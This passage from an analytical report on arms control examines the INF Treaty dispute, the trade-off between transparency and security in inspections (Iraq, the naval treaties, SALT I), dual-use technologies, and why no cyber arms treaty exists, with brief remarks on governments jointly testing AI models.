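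Three days later the board told North Korea to open the two sites. China, an old ally of North Korea, agreed only after the others softened the wording. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but its 1994 agreement with the United States put off any inspection of the two sites for at least five years. The photographs had persuaded the board, and Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, saw them as a useful precedent for giving the agency national intelligence.

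The case also raises a problem for Carnegie and Carson's theory, because they class North Korea as a country that Washington expected to give way. Froscher (2019), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, reports that in December 1991 American intelligence officials judged that economic sanctions would not make North Korea abandon its weapons programme. If policymakers still believed this a year later, when they began to show the IAEA the photographs, the theory would have predicted that they would keep the photographs secret, because a North Korean bomb might have led its neighbours to want one.

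### Allies who depend on another state's weapons

A country may build its own nuclear weapons if it doubts that its ally will protect it. Froscher, a former CIA analyst, says that Taiwan and South Korea both decided to do so in the mid-1970s, largely because they doubted American guarantees. In South Korea's case, Nixon had withdrawn an American infantry division while the threat from North Korea seemed to be growing. The United States discovered both programmes early and stopped them.

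Briefings alone might not have reassured either country, because neither's problem was a lack of information. But consultation can show a protector which concessions its allies will accept. In 1991 American officials wanted both Koreas to give up reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. They worried that Japan would object because it reprocessed its own fuel, so they asked Tokyo first and were ready to reconsider. Japan supported the idea. Later that year the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two Koreas promised to give up both nuclear weapons and reprocessing. South Korea accepted the loss of weapons that had protected it, though American troops stayed.

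Consulting its European allies made it easier for the United States to negotiate. In 1979, NATO decided both to deploy American missiles in Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks. Because the allies had approved both steps, the United States could bargain over the missiles without seeming to abandon its allies.

Consultation also gives allies a chance to block a deal. Rusk's objection to dropping the multilateral force in 1963 is one example. Egel and Vaynman expect a regional agreement in East Asia to be harder to reach than one between the United States and China alone. They point out that Japan, South Korea and the United States each rank threats differently.

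### Persuading NATO that Russia had cheated

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges starting at 500 kilometres, but it let either side test a missile over the banned distances from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew a new missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal, but the two tests together let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

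To prove this, the United States had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this probably meant revealing advanced methods, such as intercepting the data that a missile transmits in flight. Russia denied the charge and asked for more information. Coats says it asked in order to find out how the Americans had detected the violation.

The United States had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and raised it with Russia in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). When the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, it did not name the missile or describe its evidence. It released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, only in late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but insisted that its range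 was legal.

In July 2018, NATO as a whole said that Russia "appears" to be violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (NATO, 2019). In October, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, which surprised most of the allies. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, publicly explained Russia's missile test flights at the end of November, and on 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in "material breach". In return, Germany and other allies won a final 60 days for diplomacy (*U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, The Moscow Times, 2018). Russia did not comply, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

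More than four years passed between the first public accusation and the allies' joint finding. In that time Russia finished testing the missile and deployed several battalions of it. By then, Russia would have had to destroy working weapons to comply, rather than just cancel a programme, and the United States had already said it was leaving the treaty. The lack of public proof also made retaliation risky. PONARS Eurasia's *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Resolve the INF Treaty Crisis* warned that a strong American response could give Russia an excuse to abandon the treaty.

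Earlier disclosure might not have saved the treaty. Russia had long complained that the treaty did not bind neighbours such as China, and Coats thought Moscow probably wanted to be free of it. But earlier proof would have let the allies apply pressure while Russia could still comply without giving up much.

Egel and Vaynman suggest that states can avoid part of this problem by collecting information under a treaty. Such information is easier to share because the other side already knows how the state got it. They say that flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph each other's territory, were critical in helping Washington respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. The INF Treaty's inspections, by contrast, had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on secret sources.

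### Do better defences make a deal less necessary?

The stag hunt used earlier for offensive weapons shows why shared warnings and defences can help or hinder a deal. In that game, a state's payoff was 4 if both sides held back, 3 if it armed alone, 2 if both armed and 0 if only its rival armed. Holding back was therefore worthwhile only if the state was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same.

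If warnings from allies raise that 0 to 1, the confidence the state needs falls to one-half. But if better defences also make an arms race more bearable, raising its value from 2 to 3, the required confidence goes back up to two-thirds. The gain from a limit also falls from 2 to 1, so the state has less reason to put up with hard negotiations.

There is less historical evidence for this effect than for the other two. In June 2019, as the INF Treaty was about to end, NATO's defence ministers said that their response might include more surveillance and better air and missile defences. They were planning for the treaty's end, which suggests that they saw defences as a partial substitute for a limit on missiles. Their statement does not show that better defences would have made them less keen to save the treaty.

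Shared defences can also alarm a rival. Russia complained that launchers for American missile interceptors in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia offered to demonstrate its own missile if the United States would prove that the launchers could not do this. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

### Software flaws

A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep it secret and use it to break into a rival's computers. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide together under rules that the White House published in 2017. They consider how widely used the software is, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying. They can also warn allied governments in secret without telling the manufacturer.

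Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a government as a weapon, and an enemy that found it would cause 20 in damage to that government's country and 20 to its allies. If the government counts only its own losses, it will keep the flaw secret unless the chance of an enemy finding it exceeds 50%. If it counts its allies' losses too, the threshold falls to 25%, so allies have good reason to want a say in the decision.

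Allies also suffer when secrets leak. In 2017 someone published a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency. Hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many computers did not have it.

By 2026, AI models were finding software flaws in bulk. A rival with a similar model is more likely to find the same flaw, so a secret flaw loses its value sooner and the case for disclosing it grows stronger. But the people who repair software may not keep up, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is a tempting target for theft. If a government shares such a list with ten allies and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking it before the repairs are ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. It may be safer to warn allies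 first about the flaws that endanger them most, or to send them a way to block an attack without explaining the flaw.

### Testing AI models together

Allied governments have also begun to test AI models together. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Among other things, they checked whether the models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. In 2025 institutes from a wider group of countries, including Singapore, Japan, Canada and South Korea, tested how AI agents handled fraud, sensitive information and hacking tasks. One aim was to learn how much the results depended on the language and on how each institute ran the test.

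These tests are less like pooled intelligence than they seem, because the institutes mostly examine models that companies have agreed to show them. They can also test models that Chinese companies publish, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but they cannot test a model that a rival keeps secret.

Common tests could still help allies enforce a future limit on AI. If they had already agreed how to measure a dangerous ability, they might agree that a rival's model had it more quickly than NATO reached agreement over the Russian missile. But they would face the disclosure dilemma again if the evidence came from a spy in the rival's laboratory, or if publishing the results taught others how to give a model the same ability.

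## How can a state prove compliance without exposing its defences?

A state that is keeping to a limit usually wants its rival to know. It could let inspectors go wherever they like, but inspectors searching a base for banned missiles would also see how many guards it has, what other weapons it holds and where a bomb would do the most damage. If the rival could use that knowledge in a war or an arms race, the state may be less safe with a verified limit than with no limit.

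In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Without it, rivals would not need to trust each other, because each could watch the other closely enough to catch any cheating at once. As early as 1951, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets.

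### Who moves, and what monitoring reveals

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states in a dispute. The arming state may build a new weapon, and the monitoring state wants to stop it. In each period they take these steps:

1. The monitoring state either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
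2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and rejection ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. The effort may fail, in which case it has to try again.
4. The monitoring state may see signs of a failed effort. It always learns of a successful one, because the arming state wants to use its new power as leverage.

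In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss an effort to arm but never raises a false alarm. Openness makes detection more likely, but it may also help the monitoring state in a later conflict. In an appendix, they let both states arm and monitor each other and find similar results.

Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out. Its rival already expects a weapons programme, so the state has no need to hide it, but it does not want the rival to learn things that would help in a conflict. A state that refuses inspections may therefore have no banned weapons.

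### When spying is enough

In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spies. In an open deal, the arming state also allows cooperative monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors. In both, the monitoring state offers better terms as long as it sees no cheating, and the deal ends if it sees any.

A closed deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

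The symbols mean:

- **δ**: the weight on the next period, called *w* in the earlier examples
- **λ**: the chance that one period's covert effort produces the weapon
- **τ**: the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not succeeded
- **S**: what the two sides together save by having a deal, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance
- **k**: the cost of one period's effort
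- **W**: what the arming state can expect in future if it gets the weapon
- **V**: what it can expect if the deal ends before it gets the weapon

The left side is the expected punishment. The cheating state loses its reward if its effort succeeds, because success reveals the weapon, or if the effort fails and the monitoring state detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of the effort.

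Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 5. If λ is 0.1, the condition becomes:

0.9(0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5

0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.40, so τ ≥ 0.38

The monitoring state must have at least a 38% chance of detecting each failed effort. The required chance rises steeply if the arming state can build the weapon faster:

| Chance that one period's effort succeeds (λ) | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating (τ) |
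|---|---|
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 25% | No level is high enough |

These figures hold S and V fixed to show the effect of λ alone. In the full model, both depend on the costs of arming and conflict, so a change in λ can change them too. Coe and Vaynman rule out cases like the last row by assuming that periods are short enough that a covert effort rarely succeeds before the other side can react.

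A less valuable weapon needs less monitoring. If W − V is 2.5 instead of 5, the required chance of detection at λ = 0.2 falls from 93% to 31%. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman think that holding a technically advanced state to 100 nuclear weapons would take less monitoring than holding it to none. One secret bomb is worth far less to a state that already has 100 than to a state that has none. But a ban, such as the INF Treaty's, has the advantage that inspectors don't need to count weapons.

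### How much openness is too much?

If satellites and spies cannot reach the required level of detection, the arming state can make up the difference by opening itself to inspection. But an open deal has to meet a second condition, because inspection gives each side another way to break it. The monitoring state can use what the inspectors learn to attack or to build up its own forces, and the arming state can expel the inspectors and then start to arm.

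With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a dispute worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Suppose the arming state could get 3 by expelling the inspectors and the monitoring state could get 6 by exploiting what it knows. Together they need 9, so some division of the 10 will satisfy both. If greater openness raises the monitoring state's 6 to 8, they need 11, and no division will satisfy both.

Openness must therefore be high enough for detection but low enough to prevent exploitation. Suppose the monitoring state would exploit any openness above 80%. When λ is 0.1, the two states can agree on any level between 38% and 80%. When λ is 0.2, they need at least 93%, so they cannot agree, even though a deal would leave both better off. The monitoring state might sincerely promise not to use what it learned, but the arming state has no reason to rely on the promise.

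How much inspection a state will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Inspectors can check a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs they might have to search many military bases, because the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. In reply to critics who called this a loophole, they argue that Iran might have rejected any deal that opened its bases, since the United States could have used the visits to choose targets.

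If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum. Coe and Vaynman conclude that rivals could then always make a deal, however hostile they were and however tempting the weapon. This is a bold claim, and it assumes that the monitoring state can be relied on to reward compliance, which Iraq had reason to doubt.

### Iraq's inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It made the lifting of sanctions depend on compliance and, as the Arms Control Association explains, put the burden of proof on Iraq. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected the rest.

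Iraq soon made its own compliance almost impossible to prove. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, recounts that in 1991 Saddam Hussein had his stocks destroyed in secret, along with most of the records that could have confirmed their destruction. His officials then admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew. In August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb, fled to Jordan and began to talk. Iraq responded by leading inspectors to boxes of documents at Kamil's chicken farm. Western governments took this as further proof of Iraq's skill at deception, though the CIA later judged it a genuine attempt to disclose the truth.

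According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had to reveal a great deal to satisfy Washington because it still had the scientists to restart its weapons programmes, and American intelligence had badly underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. Enough openness would have shown that the weapons were gone. American investigators with free access to the country established this after the 2003 invasion, at a small fraction of the cost of the war.

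But Saddam could not safely allow that much openness, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at such places. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

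This explains Iraq's conduct in the late 1990s better than its conduct in 1991, when it plainly did have something to hide. That September, Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about the nuclear weapons programme.

Saddam himself gave a different reason after his capture. He told the FBI that he had refused to readmit inspectors mainly because of Iran, according to UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009). The FBI's notes, as quoted by Fox News, say he thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage". Coe and Vaynman reject the common theory that he wanted Iran to believe he still had banned weapons. The notes are closer to their own theory, except that Iran, not the United States, would have exploited what the inspectors saw. However, the account he gave as a prisoner is weaker evidence of his motives than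 recordings from the time.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* offers a stronger alternative explanation, that Saddam resisted because he came to believe sanctions would never end. "I have given them everything," he complained to his advisers in August 1991. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing his government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

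In the model, a state that expects no reward for compliance has no reason to accept inspections, even harmless ones. Coe and Vaynman therefore overstate the trade-off's role when they write that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, without it. A government that wanted to remove Saddam was likely both to exploit inspections and to withhold any reward for allowing them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that the inspectors' demands threatened Saddam's rule, but gives that threat more weight after 1998 than before.

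### Warships, but not armies or aircraft

The great powers limited their large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930. They could do this without inspections because a battleship took years to build, in a yard that spies and journalists could watch. A French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". The British Admiralty accepted that a rival might add a few extra tons undetected, but expected to hear about any large violation. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high.

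The same governments could not agree on armies or air forces. A country with conscription had many trained men it could call up quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have kept track of both. British and French officials believed that Allied inspectors had done so in Germany, which had to admit them after its defeat. They may have been too confident. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could produce both civilian and military goods, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a historian's finding that one German firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

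France would not accept limits on land or air forces without inspections, which Britain refused to allow. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had dwindled "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

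The model fits the American worry well, since Japan was a likely enemy, but it fits Britain's less well because ministers were partly afraid of what France, a friendly country, would find out. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and inspections would have shown how little help it could send. The model doesn't account for the harm Britain would have suffered if France, its partner, had lost confidence in it.

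Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had limited warships because they saw them as offensive. They found little sign of this in the British and American records. Negotiators discussed whether weapons were offensive, but this did not determine which ones the powers limited. Coe and Vaynman add that rivals can gain from limiting defensive weapons too, because both sides save money.

Warships were easy to count, which helps explain why the naval treaties could do without inspections. The difficulty of monitoring explains less about the failure at Geneva, because inspections would not have given France the guarantees it wanted against Germany or persuaded Germany to stay disarmed. Monitoring also does not explain why the naval limits ended. Warships were as easy to count in the mid-1930s as in 1922, but Japan's government no longer wanted to be bound.

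### The missile freeze and SALT I

During the Cold War, the superpowers chose which weapons activities to limit partly by what each could observe from outside the other's territory. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a test from an earthquake. Moscow said compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. But in 1959 it had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets to protect, so it did not object to foreign inspectors on principle.

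In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately had doubts too, because inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences. They decided they did not want Soviet visitors in American missile plants, but they saw no other way to check a freeze.

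Eight years later, the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which included limits on long-range missiles and relied on satellites for monitoring. Satellites could see launchers but could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made a closed deal possible after an open one had been impossible.

Vaynman gives a different explanation in her later work with Tristan Volpe. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but it struggled to distinguish the space programme from the missile force because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 most new missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change in the rockets had little to do with better satellites.

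The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 a freeze would have locked in a large American lead, but by the early 1970s the two sides were roughly equal. The failure in 1964 and the success in 1972 do not show which of these changes mattered most. The switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers is better evidence, because neither equal numbers nor new rocket designs would have required it.

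Coe and Vaynman's evidence has other limits. They chose three major contests instead of drawing a sample. These contests account for a large share of the world's arming, but that does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. For the Cold War, they compare only two pairs of negotiations in detail, and most of the records are American.

Those records also show that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not itself have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. A negotiation that appears to break down over inspections may therefore have failed for another reason.

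The severity of the trade-off also depends on more than the weapon itself. Soviet leaders accepted inspections under the INF Treaty partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than valuable secrets. Political change can therefore make the trade-off seem less severe, so it is hard to separate Coe and Vaynman's explanation from Jervis's view that reform in Moscow came first.

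Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control mostly results from the trade-off, since enough inspection would satisfy even the most suspicious politicians. This may be true of people who fear only cheating, but inspection would not win over someone like Trachtenberg, who also objects to the rival's aims.

### When weapons look like civilian goods

The interwar powers could have made cheating easy to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but giving up civilian lorries and cars was too great a sacrifice. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, though the difficulty this creates varies greatly. Vaynman and Volpe trace this variation to two properties of the technology.

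Civil-military distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is separate from the question that divided the Geneva experts, because people who disagree about whether a tank is offensive can still see that it is military. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use.

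Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. An inspector looking for armed models at a drone factory may also find weak points in unarmed military drones and learn how many the factory could build in a war, along with trade secrets about their power systems. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns very little about the army.

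Both properties fit into the earlier model. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the minimum level of openness rises. When a technology is widely integrated, the maximum falls. Vaynman and Volpe applied this idea to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Some of these changed over time, so they make up 29 episodes:

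| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles. 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Inspections are risky but seldom essential. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and tanks |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Inspections are essential but fairly safe. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone", where inspections are both essential and dangerous. 5 episodes: cyber weapons; recent drones; motor vehicles; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 |

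In the largest group, the 16 episodes at the top right, states found ways to protect their secrets. In eight of them, including the naval treaties, states did without cooperative monitoring. In seven others they restricted inspections. The Korean armistice, for example, allowed inspectors to count weapons only at certain ports of entry.

Nuclear technology shows why states may accept intrusive inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites can find the plant but cannot show what it is producing the uranium for. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. In the records that Vaynman and Volpe cite, however, the officials did not mention any danger to their armed forces. They also thought inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a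 bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

### Why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed

Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had no inspections. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States helped to keep it that way by opposing stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its research on defences against biological weapons.

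Space technology is their best evidence, because it moved from the easiest zone to the hardest while the rivals stayed the same. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The agreement had no verification provisions because American intelligence was confident that it could tell an armed satellite from a scientific one. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs. Spacecraft also became able to manoeuvre and dock, which meant the same craft could be used to repair a satellite or wreck it.

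The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three periods between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Americans suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because many systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing sensitive information.

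The collapse of détente probably does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. Their first round of talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in June 1979 they signed SALT II, a further limit on long-range missiles. In the late 1980s they again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons while they were working out detailed inspections for missiles. Relations were the same in both sets of talks, so the difference in outcomes probably had something to do with the technology. Each side may also have cared more about keeping the option of attacking satellites than about keeping particular missiles.

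### How strong is the pattern?

The pattern across all 29 episodes is less conclusive than the space case. Only two episodes are in the easiest zone and five in the hardest, so reclassifying one or two would change the pattern. Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves, knowing which technologies states had managed to limit. They published their rules and checked whether different definitions would change the scores, but some of the categories are debatable. For instance, they count "motor vehicles" as one technology but tanks and other armoured vehicles as another.

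Vaynman and Volpe took some care not to favour their own theory. They left out components and supporting technologies such as semiconductors, combustion engines and satellite navigation, most of which would fall in the dead zone. No treaty limits these, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But a missing treaty is evidence of a monitoring problem only if governments would otherwise have wanted one, and Vaynman and Volpe explain that states had little reason to limit these technologies. The same is probably true of ordinary motor vehicles, which they did include.

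The study also groups very different agreements together: limits that rivals chose freely, limits that victors imposed, and export controls that keep technology from third parties. Germany accepted intrusive inspections after 1918 because it had lost a war, so its case is weak evidence of what two equal rivals would accept.

The theory is also hard to refute outside the dead zone. In two of the other three zones, Vaynman and Volpe expect only modest prospects for agreement, so either an agreement or a failure can fit the theory. They count the failed freeze of 1964 as consistent with it because states sometimes cannot find a way to monitor a technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention because it worked badly. The theory's clearest prediction is that rivals will not reach a well-verified limit on a technology in the dead zone, and one such agreement would be strong evidence against the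 theory.

States may be able to prove compliance while revealing less about their defences. Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying, but the CIA infiltrated UNSCOM, which was also meant to be neutral. Sensors can sometimes verify compliance with less risk. At a Soviet missile plant, American inspectors used an X-ray device that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a similar one the treaty allowed.

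Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. For technologies there, they suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. A rule against destroying satellites, for example, needs no inspectors, because an attack would leave wreckage that other countries could track. But nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

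## Why is there no treaty limiting cyber weapons?

A cyber weapon is computer code written or used to damage or disrupt computers, or the machines and services that depend on them. Many states have such code and all states are vulnerable to it, but no treaty limits what they may build or keep. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this, because cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian software and inspectors looking for them would also see much else. But governments may also think a treaty would soon be out of date or impossible to enforce, or may not want a limit at all.

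### Four obstacles

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, identify four obstacles:

- **Measuring strength.** Negotiators can count warheads, but counting code means little when its owner can delete it and write it again. Many cyber weapons also work against only one particular system. Hackers' skill is easier to judge than their stock of weapons, but a treaty can hardly limit skill, especially when private companies have much of it.
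- **Predicting effects.** New nuclear weapons took years to develop, and rivals could often watch. New ways of breaking into computers appear with little or no warning, so a treaty might be obsolete by the time states signed it.
- **Monitoring.** People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks.
- **Enforcement.** A victim has to work out who broke the treaty and then convince the other members, perhaps long after the event. It may have no means of replying in kind, and a physical response to purely digital damage may look excessive.

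Measuring strength matters less for a ban than for a cap, because a ban doesn't set a number of weapons to check against. The speed of development is a harder problem. A skilled team may need only weeks to write an attack program, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, no level of detection deters cheating if a secret effort is likely enough to succeed before the other side can react.

Attribution has improved, as Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge, but mistakes are still possible. In *Keep Dreaming*, Burgers and Robinson (2018) describe how American officials during the Clinton presidency suspected Iraq of breaking into government computers. The hackers turned out to be four teenagers: two Americans, a Canadian and an Israeli. The officials had believed the wrong explanation for several days, which is long enough to matter in a crisis.

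### Why checking looks like attacking

Cyber weapons are an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off. To be sure that a state had no banned code, inspectors would have to see nearly everything, but the state could safely show them almost nothing because they might learn about flaws in its networks. An attacker often needs little more than knowledge of those flaws, whereas an inspector who learns where to aim at a missile base still needs a missile.

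Satellites can photograph a missile field from orbit, but a spy has to break into a government's network to inspect it without permission. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the target cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, collecting ordinary intelligence or preparing an attack. Burgers and Robinson add that a missile silo's hatch opens before a launch, while a cyber attack gives no such visible warning.

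Suppose a state detects 50 foreign intrusions a year, of which 40 are spying and 10 are preparations for an attack. Confronting the intruder does the state 5 units of harm if the intrusion was only spying, and ignoring it does 30 units if it was preparation for an attack. Confrontation is worthwhile if the chance that an intrusion is preparation for an attack is above one in seven. Here the chance is one in five, so the state confronts every intruder.

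Now suppose a treaty lets rivals check compliance by hacking, which adds 50 harmless intrusions. The chance that any given intruder is preparing an attack falls to one in ten, so the state does better to ignore them all, including the ten that are preparing attacks. If it keeps confronting intruders, it will confront 90 harmless ones instead of 40. Monitoring by hacking would therefore either let attackers go unchallenged or cause the crises that the treaty was meant to prevent.

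### Do governments want a limit?

A treaty that strictly limited access to foreign networks would also deprive governments of information they use in peacetime. Nuclear missiles sit unused, but intelligence agencies break into foreign networks every day, and the access they gain for spying can often be used for an attack.

In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, governments see high military value in cyber weapons, and the public does not find them horrible enough to offset it. In *What does cyber arms control look like?*, Futter (2020) noted that about 200,000 people died in the atomic bombings of 1945, while nobody had yet died as a direct result of a cyber attack.

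Research on attacks is also useful for defence, so Burgers and Robinson conclude that a state restricting it at home would weaken its security industry and gain little. They compare this with the American attempt in the 1990s to control exports of strong encryption. Opponents published the source code of one encryption program as a book and printed other code on a T-shirt.

Helene Pleil and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts for a study reported in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* They found many of the same technical obstacles, but also a lack of political will, because governments are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them.

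Governments that do want an agreement have disagreed about what kind. According to Futter, when the United States and Russia began to discuss the subject, Russia favoured a traditional treaty and the United States favoured closer cooperation between police forces. The absence of a treaty is therefore only weak evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's theory, since some governments might keep their weapons even if inspections were harmless.

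### Does cyberspace favour offence?

As with other weapons, an advantage for offence would make a cyber limit both more valuable and riskier to accept. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that offence has the advantage and nine that defence does. They include the following:

| For offence | For defence |
|---|---|
| An attacker needs to succeed only once | An attacker may have to get through several layers of protection |
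| An attacker chooses the target and the time | A defender designs the network and can watch what happens in it |
| Defenders have to keep their systems running reliably | A well-designed system can recover from an attack |
| Many organisations share the same weaknesses | There are more defenders than attackers |

Lohn finds that scholars lean towards the view that cyber weapons favour offence but have reached no consensus. He notes that cyber attacks played a limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which lends some support to those who doubt that offence has the advantage.

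The political scientist Rebecca Slayton made the best-known sceptical case in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argued that the balance depends on the skills of particular organisations, so it makes little sense to speak of one balance for all of cyberspace. In her view, attackers succeed mainly because many defenders manage their systems badly and attackers often have simpler goals, such as stealing data. Causing precise physical damage is much more expensive.

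Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. She concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, which means defence had the advantage by Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio. But she also estimated that each side valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what it spent, so the ratio probably had little influence on what either side decided.

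Costs are also very uncertain. In earlier work, Lohn and his colleagues found estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a different question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*: what happens if both sides invest more? They found that extra investment can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search it equally hard. Each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has not repaired. If *f* is the share of the defender's discoveries that lead to a repair in time, the attacker's chance of success is:

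1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *fp*)]¹⁰

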